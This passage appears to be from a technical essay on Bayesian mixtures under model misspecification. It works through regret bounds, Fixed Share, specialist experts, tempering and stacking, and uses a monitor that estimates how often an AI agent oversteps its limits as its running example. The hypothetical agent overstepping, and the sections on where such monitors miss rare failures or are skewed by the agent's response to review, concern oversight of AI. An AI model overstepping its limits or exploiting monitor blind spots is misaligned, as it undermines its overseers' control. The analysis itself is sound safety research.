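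Since the weights only rank candidates against each other, the candidate with the most weight can still predict very badly. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives an extreme example. Suppose one hypothesis is that the success rate equals some fixed value, and the other is that it is lower, with all lower values equally likely. If all n trials succeed, the data favour the fixed value by n + 1 to 1, whatever that value is. So if an agent overstepped on 99 tasks in a row, a monitor that compared an overstepping rate of 1% with a rate below 1% would favour 1% by 100 to 1.

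Relative fit can still be useful when every candidate is wrong. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* describes a test on models of how nerve cells in a patch of the brain connect. The researchers generated a complete wiring diagram from one model, removed that model from the list, and computed the posterior over the rest. The weight went to one or two models similar to the removed one, and the models with zero weight were almost all among the least similar to it. A monitor can likewise reject the 50% candidate as a description of the agent's overall rate, though not of its behaviour on long tasks.

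### Equally wrong candidates

Several candidates can be equally close to the truth. Berk gave an example in which the weights never settle among them. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) analyse a simple case in which a coin is fair but one candidate gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. Each candidate diverges from the truth by 0.020 nats per flip.

Each head raises the log-odds of the 0.6 candidate by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 nats, and each tail lowers them by the same amount. Because the coin is fair, the log-odds are a random walk with no drift, and their standard deviation after n flips is 0.405 × √n. Getting 5,050 heads in 10,000 flips would be an ordinary result for a fair coin, but it would give odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of the 0.6 candidate.

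The table gives Yang and Zhu's figures for how often the posterior stays moderate, with neither candidate above 99%.

| Flips | Standard deviation of the log-odds (nats) | Chance that neither candidate exceeds 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 41 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 128 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 405 | 0.9% |

When two candidates are equally wrong, more data makes it more common for one of them to receive nearly all the weight. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that under mild conditions the weight on either candidate tends to 0 or 1, each with probability one half. In a single long sequence, the favourite can also change repeatedly, because the log ratio of the two weights behaves like a random walk without drift, which keeps returning to zero.

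In this example, updating the weights makes the forecast worse. Equal weights would give heads exactly 50%, which is correct, but the posterior usually produces a forecast near 40% or 60%. Over 10,000 flips, the mixture loses about 190 nats more than a constant forecast of 50% would, although its total loss stays within ln 2 nats of the better candidate's.

Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, argues that the two models' weights should approach one half, since both models are false and equally far from the truth. At the very least, he argues, the chance that either weight exceeds, say, 0.9 should go to zero. His main example replaces the two fixed rates with ranges, so that one model contains every bias towards heads and the other every bias towards tails. The weight on the heads model doesn't settle at one half in this case either. Over repeated long experiments,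 it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 one time in ten.

That version does less harm to predictions. The ranges come arbitrarily close to a fair coin, and the combined estimate of the coin's rate converges to one half. Autzen recommends looking at this estimate as well as the model weights, which would reveal a problem with the choice between the two models.

Exact ties are unusual, but near-ties cause similar trouble for a long time. When Yang and Zhu moved one candidate from 0.4 to 0.42, it became slightly better than the 0.6 candidate, so it eventually wins. But after 1,000 flips, the worse candidate still had more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets, and the chance of this stays above 1% until well past 11,000 flips. The problem arises when the candidates err in opposite directions, but not when they err in the same direction, as 0.4 and 0.42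 do, where the better one wins without this trouble.

We can estimate roughly how much data a comparison needs. If the log-odds rise by μ nats per observation on average, with a standard deviation of σ, the total gain after n observations averages nμ and has a standard deviation of σ√n. These are equal at n = (σ/μ)², and the better candidate wins reliably only when n is well above that. This threshold is about 53 tasks for the monitor's 10% and 1% candidates, and about 2,400 flips for the coin with candidates 0.42 and 0.6.

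A small change to the monitor's example produces a tie. If about 7% of tasks were long, the overall violation rate would be 4.0%, and the 1% and 10% candidates would be equally wrong. After 1,000 tasks, the log-odds between them would have a standard deviation of about 15 nats. Two monitors watching identical copies of the agent could then become nearly certain of opposite conclusions.

Biologists have met this problem when using Bayesian methods to infer evolutionary trees. The first such calculation, for five species of great ape, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites. Biologists have also inferred conflicting trees from the same data under different assumptions about how DNA changes, with very high probabilities for each. Yang and Zhu suggest that the polarised behaviour of the weights may be a major factor in these high probabilities. Huggins and Miller propose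 averaging the weights over many resampled copies of the data, which makes them less erratic.

### Runs that keep doubling

A fair coin lands heads at a constant rate. Suppose instead that a coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. Laplace's sunrise rule averages over constant rates, and no constant rate describes this sequence. The last column of the table gives the rule's probability, at the end of each run, that the next flip will match the previous one, though it always lands on the other side.

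| Run | Flips so far | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 7 | 66.7% |
| 8 tails | 15 | 64.7% |
| 16 heads | 31 | 66.7% |
| 32 tails | 63 | 66.2% |
| 64 heads | 127 | 66.7% |

The latest run makes up about half of all flips so far, and earlier runs on the same side add about another sixth, so the probability stays near two thirds. The rule then favours the wrong side for the first third of the next run. These stretches of error keep recurring and getting longer, however much data is collected.

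With only two candidates, one that gives heads a probability of one third and one that gives it two thirds, the weights swing back and forth. After 31 flips, the odds are 2,048 to 1 in favour of two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails, which moves the odds to about two million to 1 in favour of one third. The next 64 are all heads, which reverses the odds again. The average log-odds per flip keeps moving between about +0.23 and −0.23 and never converges, so Shalizi's condition fails.

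If the runs all had the same length, Laplace's rule would settle near 50%, which is uninformative but stable. A better candidate would help whether the runs stay the same length or double. Over the first 1,023 flips of the doubling sequence, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of 654 nats, compared with 128 for a candidate that gives a 90% chance to a repeat of the last flip.

Any monitor that counts all past tasks equally reacts more slowly as its log grows, even without the artificial pattern of runs that double forever. If an agent oversteps on 2% of its first 10,000 tasks and an update then raises the rate to 30%, the forecast from Laplace's rule takes about 8,700 more tasks to reach 15%.

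### Intervals that are too narrow

A monitor could also estimate the violation rate from the data, instead of choosing it from a short list, and report a 95% credible interval, which is a range that contains 95% of the posterior weight. If the model is true and smooth enough, and there is plenty of data, the interval contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. This follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution.

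Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that when the model is false, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution and narrows around the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. But its credible intervals may be too wide or too narrow, even for estimating that value.

For a model with a single parameter, let V be the curvature of the expected log loss at the parameter's best value, and let D be the variance, from one observation to the next, of the slope of the log loss at that value. After n observations, the posterior's variance is about 1/(nV), while the variance of the estimate across samples is about D/(nV²), known as the sandwich formula. If the model is true, D equals V and the two variances agree. If D is larger than V, the posterior interval is too narrow.

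In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes normal data with a variance of 1, and the analyst estimates the mean. If the true variance is 4, the 95% interval for the mean is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. If the true variance is below 1, the interval is too wide. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) concludes that intervals from models with several layers of parameters can also be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution. *Variational bagging* (2025) also starts from this mismatch in width.

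A more likely cause of overly narrow intervals for the monitor is that tasks arrive in groups. If 10,000 tasks were independent, a model with one constant but unknown rate would give an estimate of about 7.6% ± 0.5 percentage points. This interval is sound for the overall rate, although the 30% rate on long tasks lies far outside it.

Now suppose the tasks arrive in batches of 50, and all tasks in a batch have the same length. A long batch produces about 15 violations and a short batch produces about one, so the total depends heavily on how many long batches arrive. The model still assumes 10,000 independent observations and gives a margin of ± 0.5 points, but the correct margin is about ± 1.6. The reported 95% interval would contain the overall rate less than half of the time. The monitor can get a more accurate margin from the same log by treating each batch's violation count as one observation,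 which leaves 200 observations.

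## Guarantees that do not need a true candidate

Even when all of a monitor's candidate models are false, its total log loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most a fixed amount, whatever the agent does. Most guarantees that hold without a true candidate are versions of this bound. The monitor can still assign almost all its probability to one candidate and misjudge every long task.

### A bound that holds on every sequence

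The dominance inequality already gives this bound, and Bayes' rule gives an exact version of it. Over a whole sequence, the rule multiplies a candidate's weight by the ratio of its probability for that sequence to the mixture's. Taking logarithms, with M for the mixture, we get

total loss of M − total loss of candidate i = ln( posterior weight of i / prior weight of i ).

No weight can exceed 1, so the difference is at most ln(1/wᵢ), as before. This bound holds on every sequence, including one that an adversary designed to mislead the monitor.

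With three equally weighted candidates, the mixture can lose at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, more than any one of them over the whole run. After the clean first task in the example, the 1% candidate's weight had risen from 0.333 to 0.414, so the mixture had lost ln(0.414/0.333), or 0.22 nats, more than that candidate. This gap can grow by at most another 0.88 nats, however long the run continues.

The table gives total log losses in nats for four possible logs of 1,000 tasks. The order of the violations doesn't affect these losses, because each candidate predicts a constant rate.

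| Violations | 1% candidate | 10% candidate | 50% candidate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 105.4 | 693.1 | 11.1 |
| 76 | 359.3 | 272.3 | 693.1 | 273.4 |
| 500 | 2,307.6 | 1,204.0 | 693.1 | 694.2 |
| 1,000 | 4,605.2 | 2,302.6 | 693.1 | 694.2 |

In every row, the mixture finishes 1.1 nats behind the best candidate, or about 0.001 nats per task.

A class that contains every constant rate needs a different calculation, because infinitely many rates can't all have the same positive weight. Takeuchi and Barron (2024) study such classes in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*. For a smooth family with d adjustable numbers, the smallest worst-case regret any forecaster can achieve over n observations is about (d/2)·ln(n/2π), plus a constant that depends on the family. For constant rates, that constant is ln π, so the regret is about 3.7 nats after 1,000 tasks and 7.1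 after a million.

Reaching that value requires a suitable prior. The Jeffreys prior, which for constant rates puts extra weight near 0 and 1, reaches it unless the best-fitting rate is close to 0 or 1. Those cases need a prior with even more weight near 0 and 1. This matters for monitoring because violation rates are often close to 0. Takeuchi and Barron find that for some less regular families, no prior confined to the family is good enough, but giving a little weight to a slightly larger family solves the problem.

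### Losses other than log loss

The consequences of a monitor's decisions may matter more than its log loss. Exponential weights, a generalisation of Bayes' rule, handles any loss between 0 and 1. After each task, the forecaster multiplies each candidate's weight by exp(−η × that candidate's loss), where η is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With log loss and η = 1, this is Bayes' rule, because exp(−log loss) is the probability the candidate gave to what happened.

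To derive the guarantee for N equally weighted candidates over T tasks, let W be the average of exp(−η × total loss) over the candidates. We can bound W from both sides:

- W is at least (1/N)·exp(−η × total loss of candidate i), because it includes that term.
- Each task multiplies W by a weighted average of exp(−η × loss). For losses between 0 and 1, this factor is at most exp(−η × average loss + η²/8), where the average uses the current weights.

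If the forecaster's own loss on each task is at most that weighted average, combining the two bounds gives

regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8.

Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the right-hand side, so the regret is at most √(T ln N / 2).

Suppose again that a review adds 1 to the monitor's loss and an unreviewed violation adds 10. The monitor chooses among three policies over 1,000 tasks: reviewing everything, for a total loss of 1,000; reviewing nothing, for an average total of 760; and reviewing only long tasks, for an average total of 360. For each task, it picks a policy at random, using the current weights as probabilities. Losses per task now range up to 10, so the bound is 10 × √(1,000 × ln 3 / 2), or 234. The monitor's expected total loss is at most 360 + 234 = 594, well below the 760 for reviewing nothing. This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't react to the reviews.

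The regret per task still goes to zero, but much more slowly than with log loss. For a few other losses, it falls about as quickly as with log loss. For squared error, the total regret can stay below half of ln N, or 0.55 for three candidates. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) shows that a single forecaster can do almost as well on both losses at once, with a regret of at most ln(2N) for log loss and half of that for squared error.

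All these bounds compare the forecaster with the best single candidate, which may be much worse than a fixed average of several. For the fair coin with one candidate at 40% heads and another at 60%, equal weights would give the perfect forecast of 50%, but Bayes' rule moves away from them. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) updates the weights more gently. With N candidates and T predictions, its log-loss regret against the best fixed average is at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N. Over 100,000 flips, this guarantees a total loss at most about 745 nats above that of the perfect forecast, while the Bayesian mixture typically loses about 2,000 nats more than the perfect forecast. On short runs, Bayes' rule does better than this guarantee.

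### A best candidate that changes

Suppose the agent commits 5 violations in its first 500 tasks, and then an update makes it commit 250 in the next 500. The best single candidate over the whole log is the 10% one, with a total loss of 666 nats, and the Bayesian mixture's loss is 667 nats. Using the 1% candidate for the first half and the 50% candidate for the second would reduce the loss to 375 nats.

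Fixed Share, an algorithm that Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, competes with schedules like this. It adds one step to the usual update:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule.
2. Take a small fraction α of each candidate's weight and divide it equally among the other candidates.

The result is the same as a Bayesian mixture over every possible schedule of candidates. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes it this way and explains that a special prior keeps the amount of computation small. Three candidates and 1,000 tasks give 3 to the power of 1,000 possible schedules, but the monitor needs to store only three weights.

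The central bound therefore applies with schedules in place of candidates, and the regret against a schedule is at most minus the logarithm of its prior weight. With one switch there are 999 points at which the change could come, so the best choice of α is 1/999. The cost is

ln 3 + ln 2 + ln 999 + 998 · ln(999/998) = 1.10 + 0.69 + 6.91 + 1.00 = 9.7 nats.

The first two terms cover the choices of the first candidate and its replacement, the third covers the switch, and the last covers the 998 points without a switch. In the example, Fixed Share's total loss is at most 384 nats, 283 fewer than the Bayesian mixture's.

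Fixed Share gains so much because it keeps every weight from becoming too small. At this α, the 50% candidate keeps a weight of at least 0.0005 through the first half, when violations are rare, and two or three violations close together are then enough to give it the largest weight. Under plain Bayes' rule, its weight relative to the 10% candidate would fall to about e^(−283), and it would need about 550 tasks at the new rate to catch up.

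The monitor must choose α without knowing how many changes will come, but a moderate error raises the limit on excess loss only slightly. With one switch, the limit is 11.1 nats at α = 1/10,000 and 16.4 at α = 1/100. If the best candidate never changes, α = 1/999 adds 1.0 nat to the ordinary limit over 1,000 tasks, and this addition grows by about one nat per thousand tasks if α stays the same. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) shows that the linear growth disappears from the bound when α matches the actual rate of switching. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes that Fixed Share becomes the ordinary Bayesian mixture at α = 0.

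The same floor on the weights limits regret within any part of the log. Over any 100 consecutive tasks, the monitor's loss is at most 7.7 nats above that of the best candidate on those tasks. The ordinary Bayesian mixture has no such limit, so it can incur a very large loss when a candidate with a long good record has a bad week. For bounded losses, *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) gives a corresponding regret bound of order √(τ ln(Nτ)) on every stretch of at most τ rounds.

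### Candidates that predict only in some contexts

So far, every candidate has had to forecast every task. A specialist, or sleeping expert, is a candidate that predicts in some contexts and is inactive in others. The forecaster averages over only the active candidates and leaves the weights of the inactive ones unchanged.

The regret bound needs only a small change to cover specialists. *MetaCURL* (2024) sets out the standard argument, which assigns each inactive specialist the active candidates' combined forecast. The ordinary bound then applies to all the candidates. On tasks where a specialist is inactive, its loss equals the forecaster's, so those tasks cancel out of the comparison. On the tasks where it is active, the forecaster's total loss exceeds the specialist's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the specialist's prior weight.

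With bounded losses, *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) proves a bound of the same form as the exponential weights bound, with the number of active rounds in place of T. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses specialists to combine temperature forecasts.

The monitor can split each of its three candidates into two specialists, one for short tasks and one for long tasks, while keeping the same three rates. This is equivalent to running a separate mixture for each kind of task, and each mixture loses at most 1.10 nats more than its best candidate. Weight then concentrates on the 1% candidate for short tasks and the 50% candidate for long tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, the monitor's expected extra loss relative to a forecaster who knows both true rates falls from about 73 nats to at most 22. Its forecast for long tasks is now too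 high instead of far too low, so a guardrail with a 15% threshold would block them.

Specialists also let the monitor add candidates during a run. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out that a new expert can be treated as inactive until it arrives. The monitor must reserve some prior weight for newcomers. It must also know which specialists are active before each forecast, so a specialist for long tasks cannot be used if nobody can tell that a task is long until it ends. The guarantee does not help on tasks where no good specialist is active.

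In their undated poster *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen apply this idea to safety. Guaranteed Safe AI is a research programme that needs a statistical model of the world. Burgess and Cohen want to assemble one from separate theories, such as a weather model and a model of politics. Ordinary Bayesian updating requires each theory to predict everything, but their partial models can leave some events unpredicted, which would let researchers verify, audit and reuse each part separately.

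The poster's main result is that if the set contains an accurate partial model, the mixture's predictions become accurate at the times when that model is active. This assumption is much weaker than realizability, because one candidate has to be true only in its own area. For log loss, the specialist bound gives a proof sketch. If a specialist with 10% of the prior weight correctly gives long tasks a 30% violation rate, the mixture's total expected KL divergence from the truth on long tasks is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, even if every candidate is wrong about short tasks. The poster only summarises the theorems, and no full paper seems to be public, so the stronger claims, including one about bounding harm, need checking.

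### The cost of a class that omits the truth

A bound that holds for every sequence applies even when an adversary chooses the sequence. In many problems, the true process is outside the model class but is not adversarial. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) ask how much regret the best possible forecaster must incur in such cases.

Their set-up has a class of candidates and a larger set of processes, any of which might be true. The regret is the forecaster's expected log loss minus that of the candidate closest to the truth, and the forecaster wants to keep the worst case small. For sequential prediction, earlier work by Feder and others had already found the minimax regret, the smallest worst case that any forecaster can achieve:

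minimax regret = max over π of [ I(data; truth) − average divergence of the truth from the class ].

Here π is a probability distribution over the possible truths, and I(data; truth) is the mutual information, which measures how much the data would reveal about which process is true. A truth far from the class raises the first term because the forecaster has more to learn. It also raises the second term, which is subtracted, because every candidate predicts badly. The hardest problems for the forecaster therefore have truths in the class or very close to it, and the minimax regret is close to what it would be if the truth were in the class.

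Vituri and Feder extend this to batch prediction, in which a forecaster sees a set of past outcomes and predicts the next one. In one of their examples, the candidates are all the constant rates from 25% to 75%, and n is 1,000. The minimax regret on the next outcome is 0.9798/2n if the true rate must also lie in that range, and 0.9816/2n if it can be anything from 0 to 100%. Allowing the wider range raises the regret by about 0.2%.

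The general result for sequential prediction depends on three conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The wider set of possible truths is itself learnable, in the sense that a forecaster could learn it with a regret per observation that goes to zero.
- Enlarging the class slightly does not make it much harder to learn.

A counterexample by Feder and Polyanskiy shows that the last of these can fail. Each observation is an infinite list of numbers with random noise. The candidates allow only the first number to have a non-zero mean, but in truth every later number may also have a small non-zero mean. The regret for the class alone grows like log n, but even the smallest enlargement of the class makes it grow like (log n)².

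The best forecaster in these results is allowed to use models from outside the class, but a real monitor can average only the candidates it has. Vituri and Feder find that for smooth families this restriction adds a fixed amount to the regret, no matter how long the run is. In sequential prediction with the 25%-to-75% class, the addition is about 0.3 bits, or 0.2 nats. Even for the worst individual sequence, it is only half a nat per adjustable number. Over 1,000 tasks, a monitor that averages over all constant rates would have a worst-case regret of about 3.2 nats if the true rate were constant and 3.7 nats if the log could contain any sequence of outcomes.

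These results mean that regret depends much more on the class than on the set of possible truths. But regret excludes the loss due to the distance between the truth and the class, such as the 68 or so nats per thousand tasks that a monitor averaging over all constant rates loses by ignoring length. Independent draws are also a doubtful assumption for an agent that its developer updates or that learns from earlier tasks. For such an agent, the bound that holds for every sequence is safer and only slightly larger.

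In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2016) considers much larger classes, allowing any set of processes with no assumption about its structure. The result still assumes that the truth is in the set. Under that assumption, some mixture of countably many members achieves the best possible worst-case average log loss per observation over an infinite run. Ryabko's later book adds a version for finite runs of n observations. For any chosen predictor, some mixture has an expected total loss at most about 8·log n higher, whichever member of the set is true.

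Mixtures can fail if the truth may lie outside the set of candidates. Ryabko describes a set for which some predictor has zero average regret whatever the truth, meaning that it does as well on average as the best candidate. But every mixture over that set has a regret of at least a fixed amount per observation for some truth.

This doesn't contradict the central bound, because the set in the example is uncountable. No list, even an infinite one, can include all its members, and no prior can give each of them positive weight. Any finite or countable list avoids the problem, so a monitor with three candidates is unaffected. The smooth families above avoid it too, but a designer who wants a class with almost unlimited flexibility could run into it.

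Ryabko's advice is to enlarge the class until it includes the true process, even if this makes good predictions impossible in some respects. The designer can model the parts they understand and leave the rest arbitrary. One of his examples is a process that is predictable only after certain events, such as rain, and can do anything at other times. I think this advice is hard to follow fully for an AI agent, since nobody can list in advance which parts of its behaviour are regular. But it supports combining specialists for the contexts people understand with a coin-toss candidate for the rest. For cases in between, Ryabko proves in his book that if some predictor in a set has an error that vanishes over time, a mixture can achieve this too, but he doesn't show how soon.

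### Mixtures that a neural network has learned

The bounds so far assume that the forecaster computes the mixture exactly. This is easy with three candidates but impossible when the candidates include all computable processes. A neural network trained on sequences from many different processes can approximate a very large mixture. If training minimises log loss perfectly, the network makes the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture in which each process's prior weight is how often it appears in training.

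But training is never perfect. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a preprint from October, measure the imperfection by η, the KL divergence from the ideal mixture to the network. The network's total squared error differs from the ideal mixture's by at most order η when averaged over processes according to their prior weights. For a single process with prior weight w, the difference can be of order η/w.

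A small example shows how an error this large can arise. Suppose η is 0.01 bits and the ideal mixture gives a certain opening sequence a probability of one in a million. A network could match the mixture everywhere except after that opening, where it gives both possible outcomes probability 1/2 for the next 10,000 predictions. Each of these predictions adds at most a millionth of a bit to the divergence, so the total stays within 0.01 bits and the training loss looks excellent. But if the true process is deterministic and always starts with that opening, the total squared error over those predictions is 5,000. The ideal mixture's total would stay below about 14 if the process had a prior weight of one in a million.

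Li and Teng prove that this is the worst that can happen, up to a constant factor, and that it can happen for infinitely many processes. They don't show how often real networks fail in this way. They assume that the true process is in the class, so this problem is in addition to misspecification. The preprint is very recent, and they state that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked.

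When a monitor uses a language model as its forecaster, this result is a reason to test rare kinds of behaviour separately, because a good average score is weak evidence that the model predicts them well. If a share λ of the training sequences comes from an important but rare family of processes, the excess error averaged over that family is at most of order ln(1/λ) + η/λ. With η at 0.01 bits and λ at 1%, η/λ is only 1 bit. Developers could lower this bound by raising λ, either by sampling more examples of violations or by generating synthetic ones.

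### What a small regret can hide

A mixture can have low regret and still predict badly, because the best candidate may be bad. In the log where all 1,000 tasks were violations, the mixture stayed within 1.1 nats of the 50% candidate, but both lost about 690 nats on a sequence that an obvious rule would have predicted almost perfectly. Regret can even be negative when the best candidate is bad, as in Vituri and Feder's example of a process that outputs either almost only 1s or almost only 0s. The best constant rate on average is 50%, which predicts poorly. A mixture of constant rates soon shifts its weight towards rates that fit the common symbol and does far better, so its regret is far below zero. Regret is therefore informative only alongside the best candidate's own loss, which the monitor can read from its log.

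Averages can hide rare failures, as they hid the violations on long tasks, and the rarer the failure, the stronger the effect. Suppose an agent causes a serious accident on one task in 100,000, and a forecaster puts the chance at one in ten million. Understating the danger a hundredfold adds only about 3.6 nats to the forecaster's expected log loss over 100,000 tasks. Forecasting 10% instead of 7.6% for ordinary violations adds about 350 nats over the same tasks. A specialist for dangerous tasks can help, but only if someone has thought of the danger and the log records when it is present.

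The last problem is that the monitor influences the agent. A regret bound scores every candidate or policy on the sequence that occurred, although a different policy might have produced a different sequence. Suppose the agent permanently stops overstepping once people have reviewed 50 of its tasks in a row. A policy that reviews every task until 100 in a row are clean, and then stops, would have a total loss of at most 150. If the monitor reviews only occasional tasks instead, the violations continue, and a run of 100 clean tasks is very unlikely. The stricter policy, scored on that log, would appear to review almost every task and have a loss of about 1,000. The monitor could then have a small measured regret even though its loss is several times what the stricter policy's would have been if used.

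## Setting the weights by other rules than Bayes

Bayes' rule moves the monitor's weight towards the single candidate model closest to the truth, even when an average of several candidates would predict better. The two main alternatives are tempering, which still uses Bayes' rule but shifts the weights more slowly, and stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast score best on held-out data.

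### Slowing Bayes' rule down

Tempered Bayes, also called generalized Bayes, raises the probability that each candidate gave to the data to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

new weight of candidate i = wᵢ · pᵢ(x₁…xₙ)^η, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the weights never change. For values in between, the rule is the same as exponential weights with log loss and a learning rate below 1.

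The power multiplies the data's contribution to the log-odds. After 100 tasks, the monitor's expected log-odds for the 10% candidate over the 1% candidate are 8.7 nats, or about 6,000 to 1. A power of 0.1 reduces them to 0.87 nats, or about 2.4 to 1. The weights on the 1%, 10% and 50% candidates are then about 0.29, 0.70 and 0.01. The resulting forecast is 7.8%, close to the true overall rate of 7.6%.

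This match doesn't last. After 1,000 tasks, the tempered log-odds reach 8.7 nats, which puts the odds back at 6,000 to 1 and the forecast at 10%. A power of 0.1 makes a thousand tasks count as a hundred, so the weight still ends up on the 10% candidate, only later. The forecast is also the same for short and long tasks, as before.

Tempering is more useful for correcting credible intervals that are too narrow. If V is the curvature and D is the slope variance from the sandwich formula, a posterior tempered with power η has a variance of about 1/(ηnV). The correct variance is D/(nV²), so the two agree when η = V/D. For normal data with a true variance of 4 and an assumed variance of 1, this gives a power of 1/4, which doubles the interval's width. For the log in which tasks arrive in batches of 50, a power of about 0.1 widens the margin from ± 0.5 points to the correct ± 1.6.

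### Good forecasts from a bad posterior

The best-known argument for tempering comes from the regression experiments of Grünwald and van Ommen. Their models predict a number y from up to 50 input variables. The first model uses none of them, the next uses one, and so on. In truth, y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus random noise. All the models assume the noise has the same variance everywhere.

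In the control experiment this assumption holds, and the noise variance is 1/40. In the other experiment, a fair coin decides whether each data point is a zero point, with every input and the output y exactly zero, or a point whose noise has variance 1/20. The average variance is still 1/40. The four-variable model still contains the correct formula for y, which the zero points fit perfectly, and it is still the nearest to the truth in KL divergence.

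On average over 30 runs, Bayes did very well in the control experiment. When the data included the zero points, it put most of its weight on models with far too many variables, and its squared error was about three times that of the best model until around 100 observations. It also underestimated its errors. Bayes eventually recovered, but this took much longer when the models could use 100 variables instead of 50. In the control experiment, the extra variables made almost no difference.

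Yet the mixture's log loss was excellent. In a run that Grünwald and van Ommen examined closely, its total log loss after about 90 observations was some 30 nats below that of the best single model, a result they call hypercompression. If the models and prior were right, the chance of a lead that large would be less than e^(−30).

An average of bad candidates can be a good forecast. Suppose a coin is fair, and three candidates give heads probabilities of 20%, 80% and 45%. The first two each lose 0.223 nats per flip relative to the truth, and the third loses only 0.005. But an equal average of the first two gives 50% and loses nothing. With constant rates, the weights soon move away from this balance. In the regression experiment, a similar effect lasted for about 100 observations. The mixture's forecast was very narrow at the zero points, which improved its log loss there a lot, and wrong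 elsewhere, which worsened its log loss by somewhat less.

A low total log loss is therefore no evidence that the candidates with the most weight describe the system well.

### SafeBayes and the choice of power

To choose the power from the data, Grünwald and van Ommen use a procedure called SafeBayes:

1. List some powers to try. Their main experiments used 25 values between 1 and 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order, and before each observation compute the tempered weights from the earlier ones.
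3. Take every candidate's log loss on the new observation, and average these losses using the current weights.
4. Choose the power with the smallest total.

The third step averages the candidates' losses, whereas an ordinary mixture averages their forecasts and then takes one loss. On the monitor's clean first task, the averaged loss is 0.27 nats and the mixture's loss is 0.23. The gap between the two losses is zero when all the candidates that have weight agree, and large when a good forecast depends on averaging candidates that disagree. SafeBayes therefore does not reward hypercompression. Choosing the power by the mixture's own log loss gave values close to 1 and did not solve the problem.

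SafeBayes soon found roughly the right number of variables. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable when half the points contain almost no information. In a simpler version of the experiment, it chose a power of about 0.4 after 100 observations. In the main experiment, it did only slightly worse than Bayes when the models were correct.

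Grünwald and van Ommen concede that their set-up was "evilly chosen". They show the failure in experiments but do not prove that it would continue forever. The effect shrank but persisted when they added a little noise to the zero points. In the 2017 version of their paper, they cite work by De Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard Bayes on several real datasets, so the problem isn't confined to artificial data.

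According to the paper's supplementary material, the power SafeBayes chooses can depend on the order of the data, even when the order has no meaning. The main convergence theorem applies to weights averaged over all past steps, and it requires a limit on the ratio between any two candidates' probabilities for the same outcome. The monitor's candidates meet that requirement, since the largest ratio is 50. The supplement also says that standard Bayes is "just fine" for someone interested only in log loss. SafeBayes chooses a power far below 1 only if the ordinary weights fail to settle. The monitor's weights settle within a few hundred tasks, so SafeBayes would usually leave its updating almost unchanged. If SafeBayes does choose a low power, the models probably need changing.

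Statisticians still disagree about how to choose the power. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes a new rule and describes several older ones. Lyddon and colleagues proposed a rule in 2019 that amounts to η = V/D for a single parameter. Syring and Martin adjust the power until the intervals contain the target value as often as they should. Zafar and Nicholls (2024) suggested a simpler test that compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. However, *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard normal linear model, this test cannot distinguish one power from another at any sample size.

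*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a result that forecasts from a single model hardly depend on the power when there is plenty of data. The width of the intervals still depends on it.

### Stacking

Stacking scores the combined forecast instead of the individual candidates. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it from single-number predictions to whole probability distributions. They choose the weights that maximise

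Σ ln( Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(xₜ | all the other observations) ),

where the outer sum runs over the observations t, the inner one runs over the candidates i, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Each candidate predicts every observation after fitting itself to all the others, so a flexible model gains nothing by memorising the data. This would normally require refitting every model once per observation, but Yao and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one fit.

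The monitor's candidates have no parameters to fit, so they always predict 1%, 10% and 50%. With a long log, the best combined forecast is 7.6%. A weighted average with about 0.27 on the 1% candidate and 0.73 on the 10% candidate gives this forecast. Stacking thus recovers the 0.0035 nats per task that the best single candidate loses on the logged outcomes.

This gain is small. Estimating a rate from n tasks adds about 1/(2n) nats of loss to each later prediction, so stacking predicts better than the 10% candidate only after roughly 150 tasks. For the fair coin with candidates at 40% and 60%, the gain is much larger because stacking settles near equal weights.

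The stacking weights also can no longer be read as probabilities that a candidate is true. The monitor could get the same 7.6% forecast by putting 0.865 on the 1% candidate, 0.135 on the 50% candidate and nothing on the 10% candidate. Both sets of weights fit the log equally well, although one gives most of the weight to the nearest candidate and the other gives it none.

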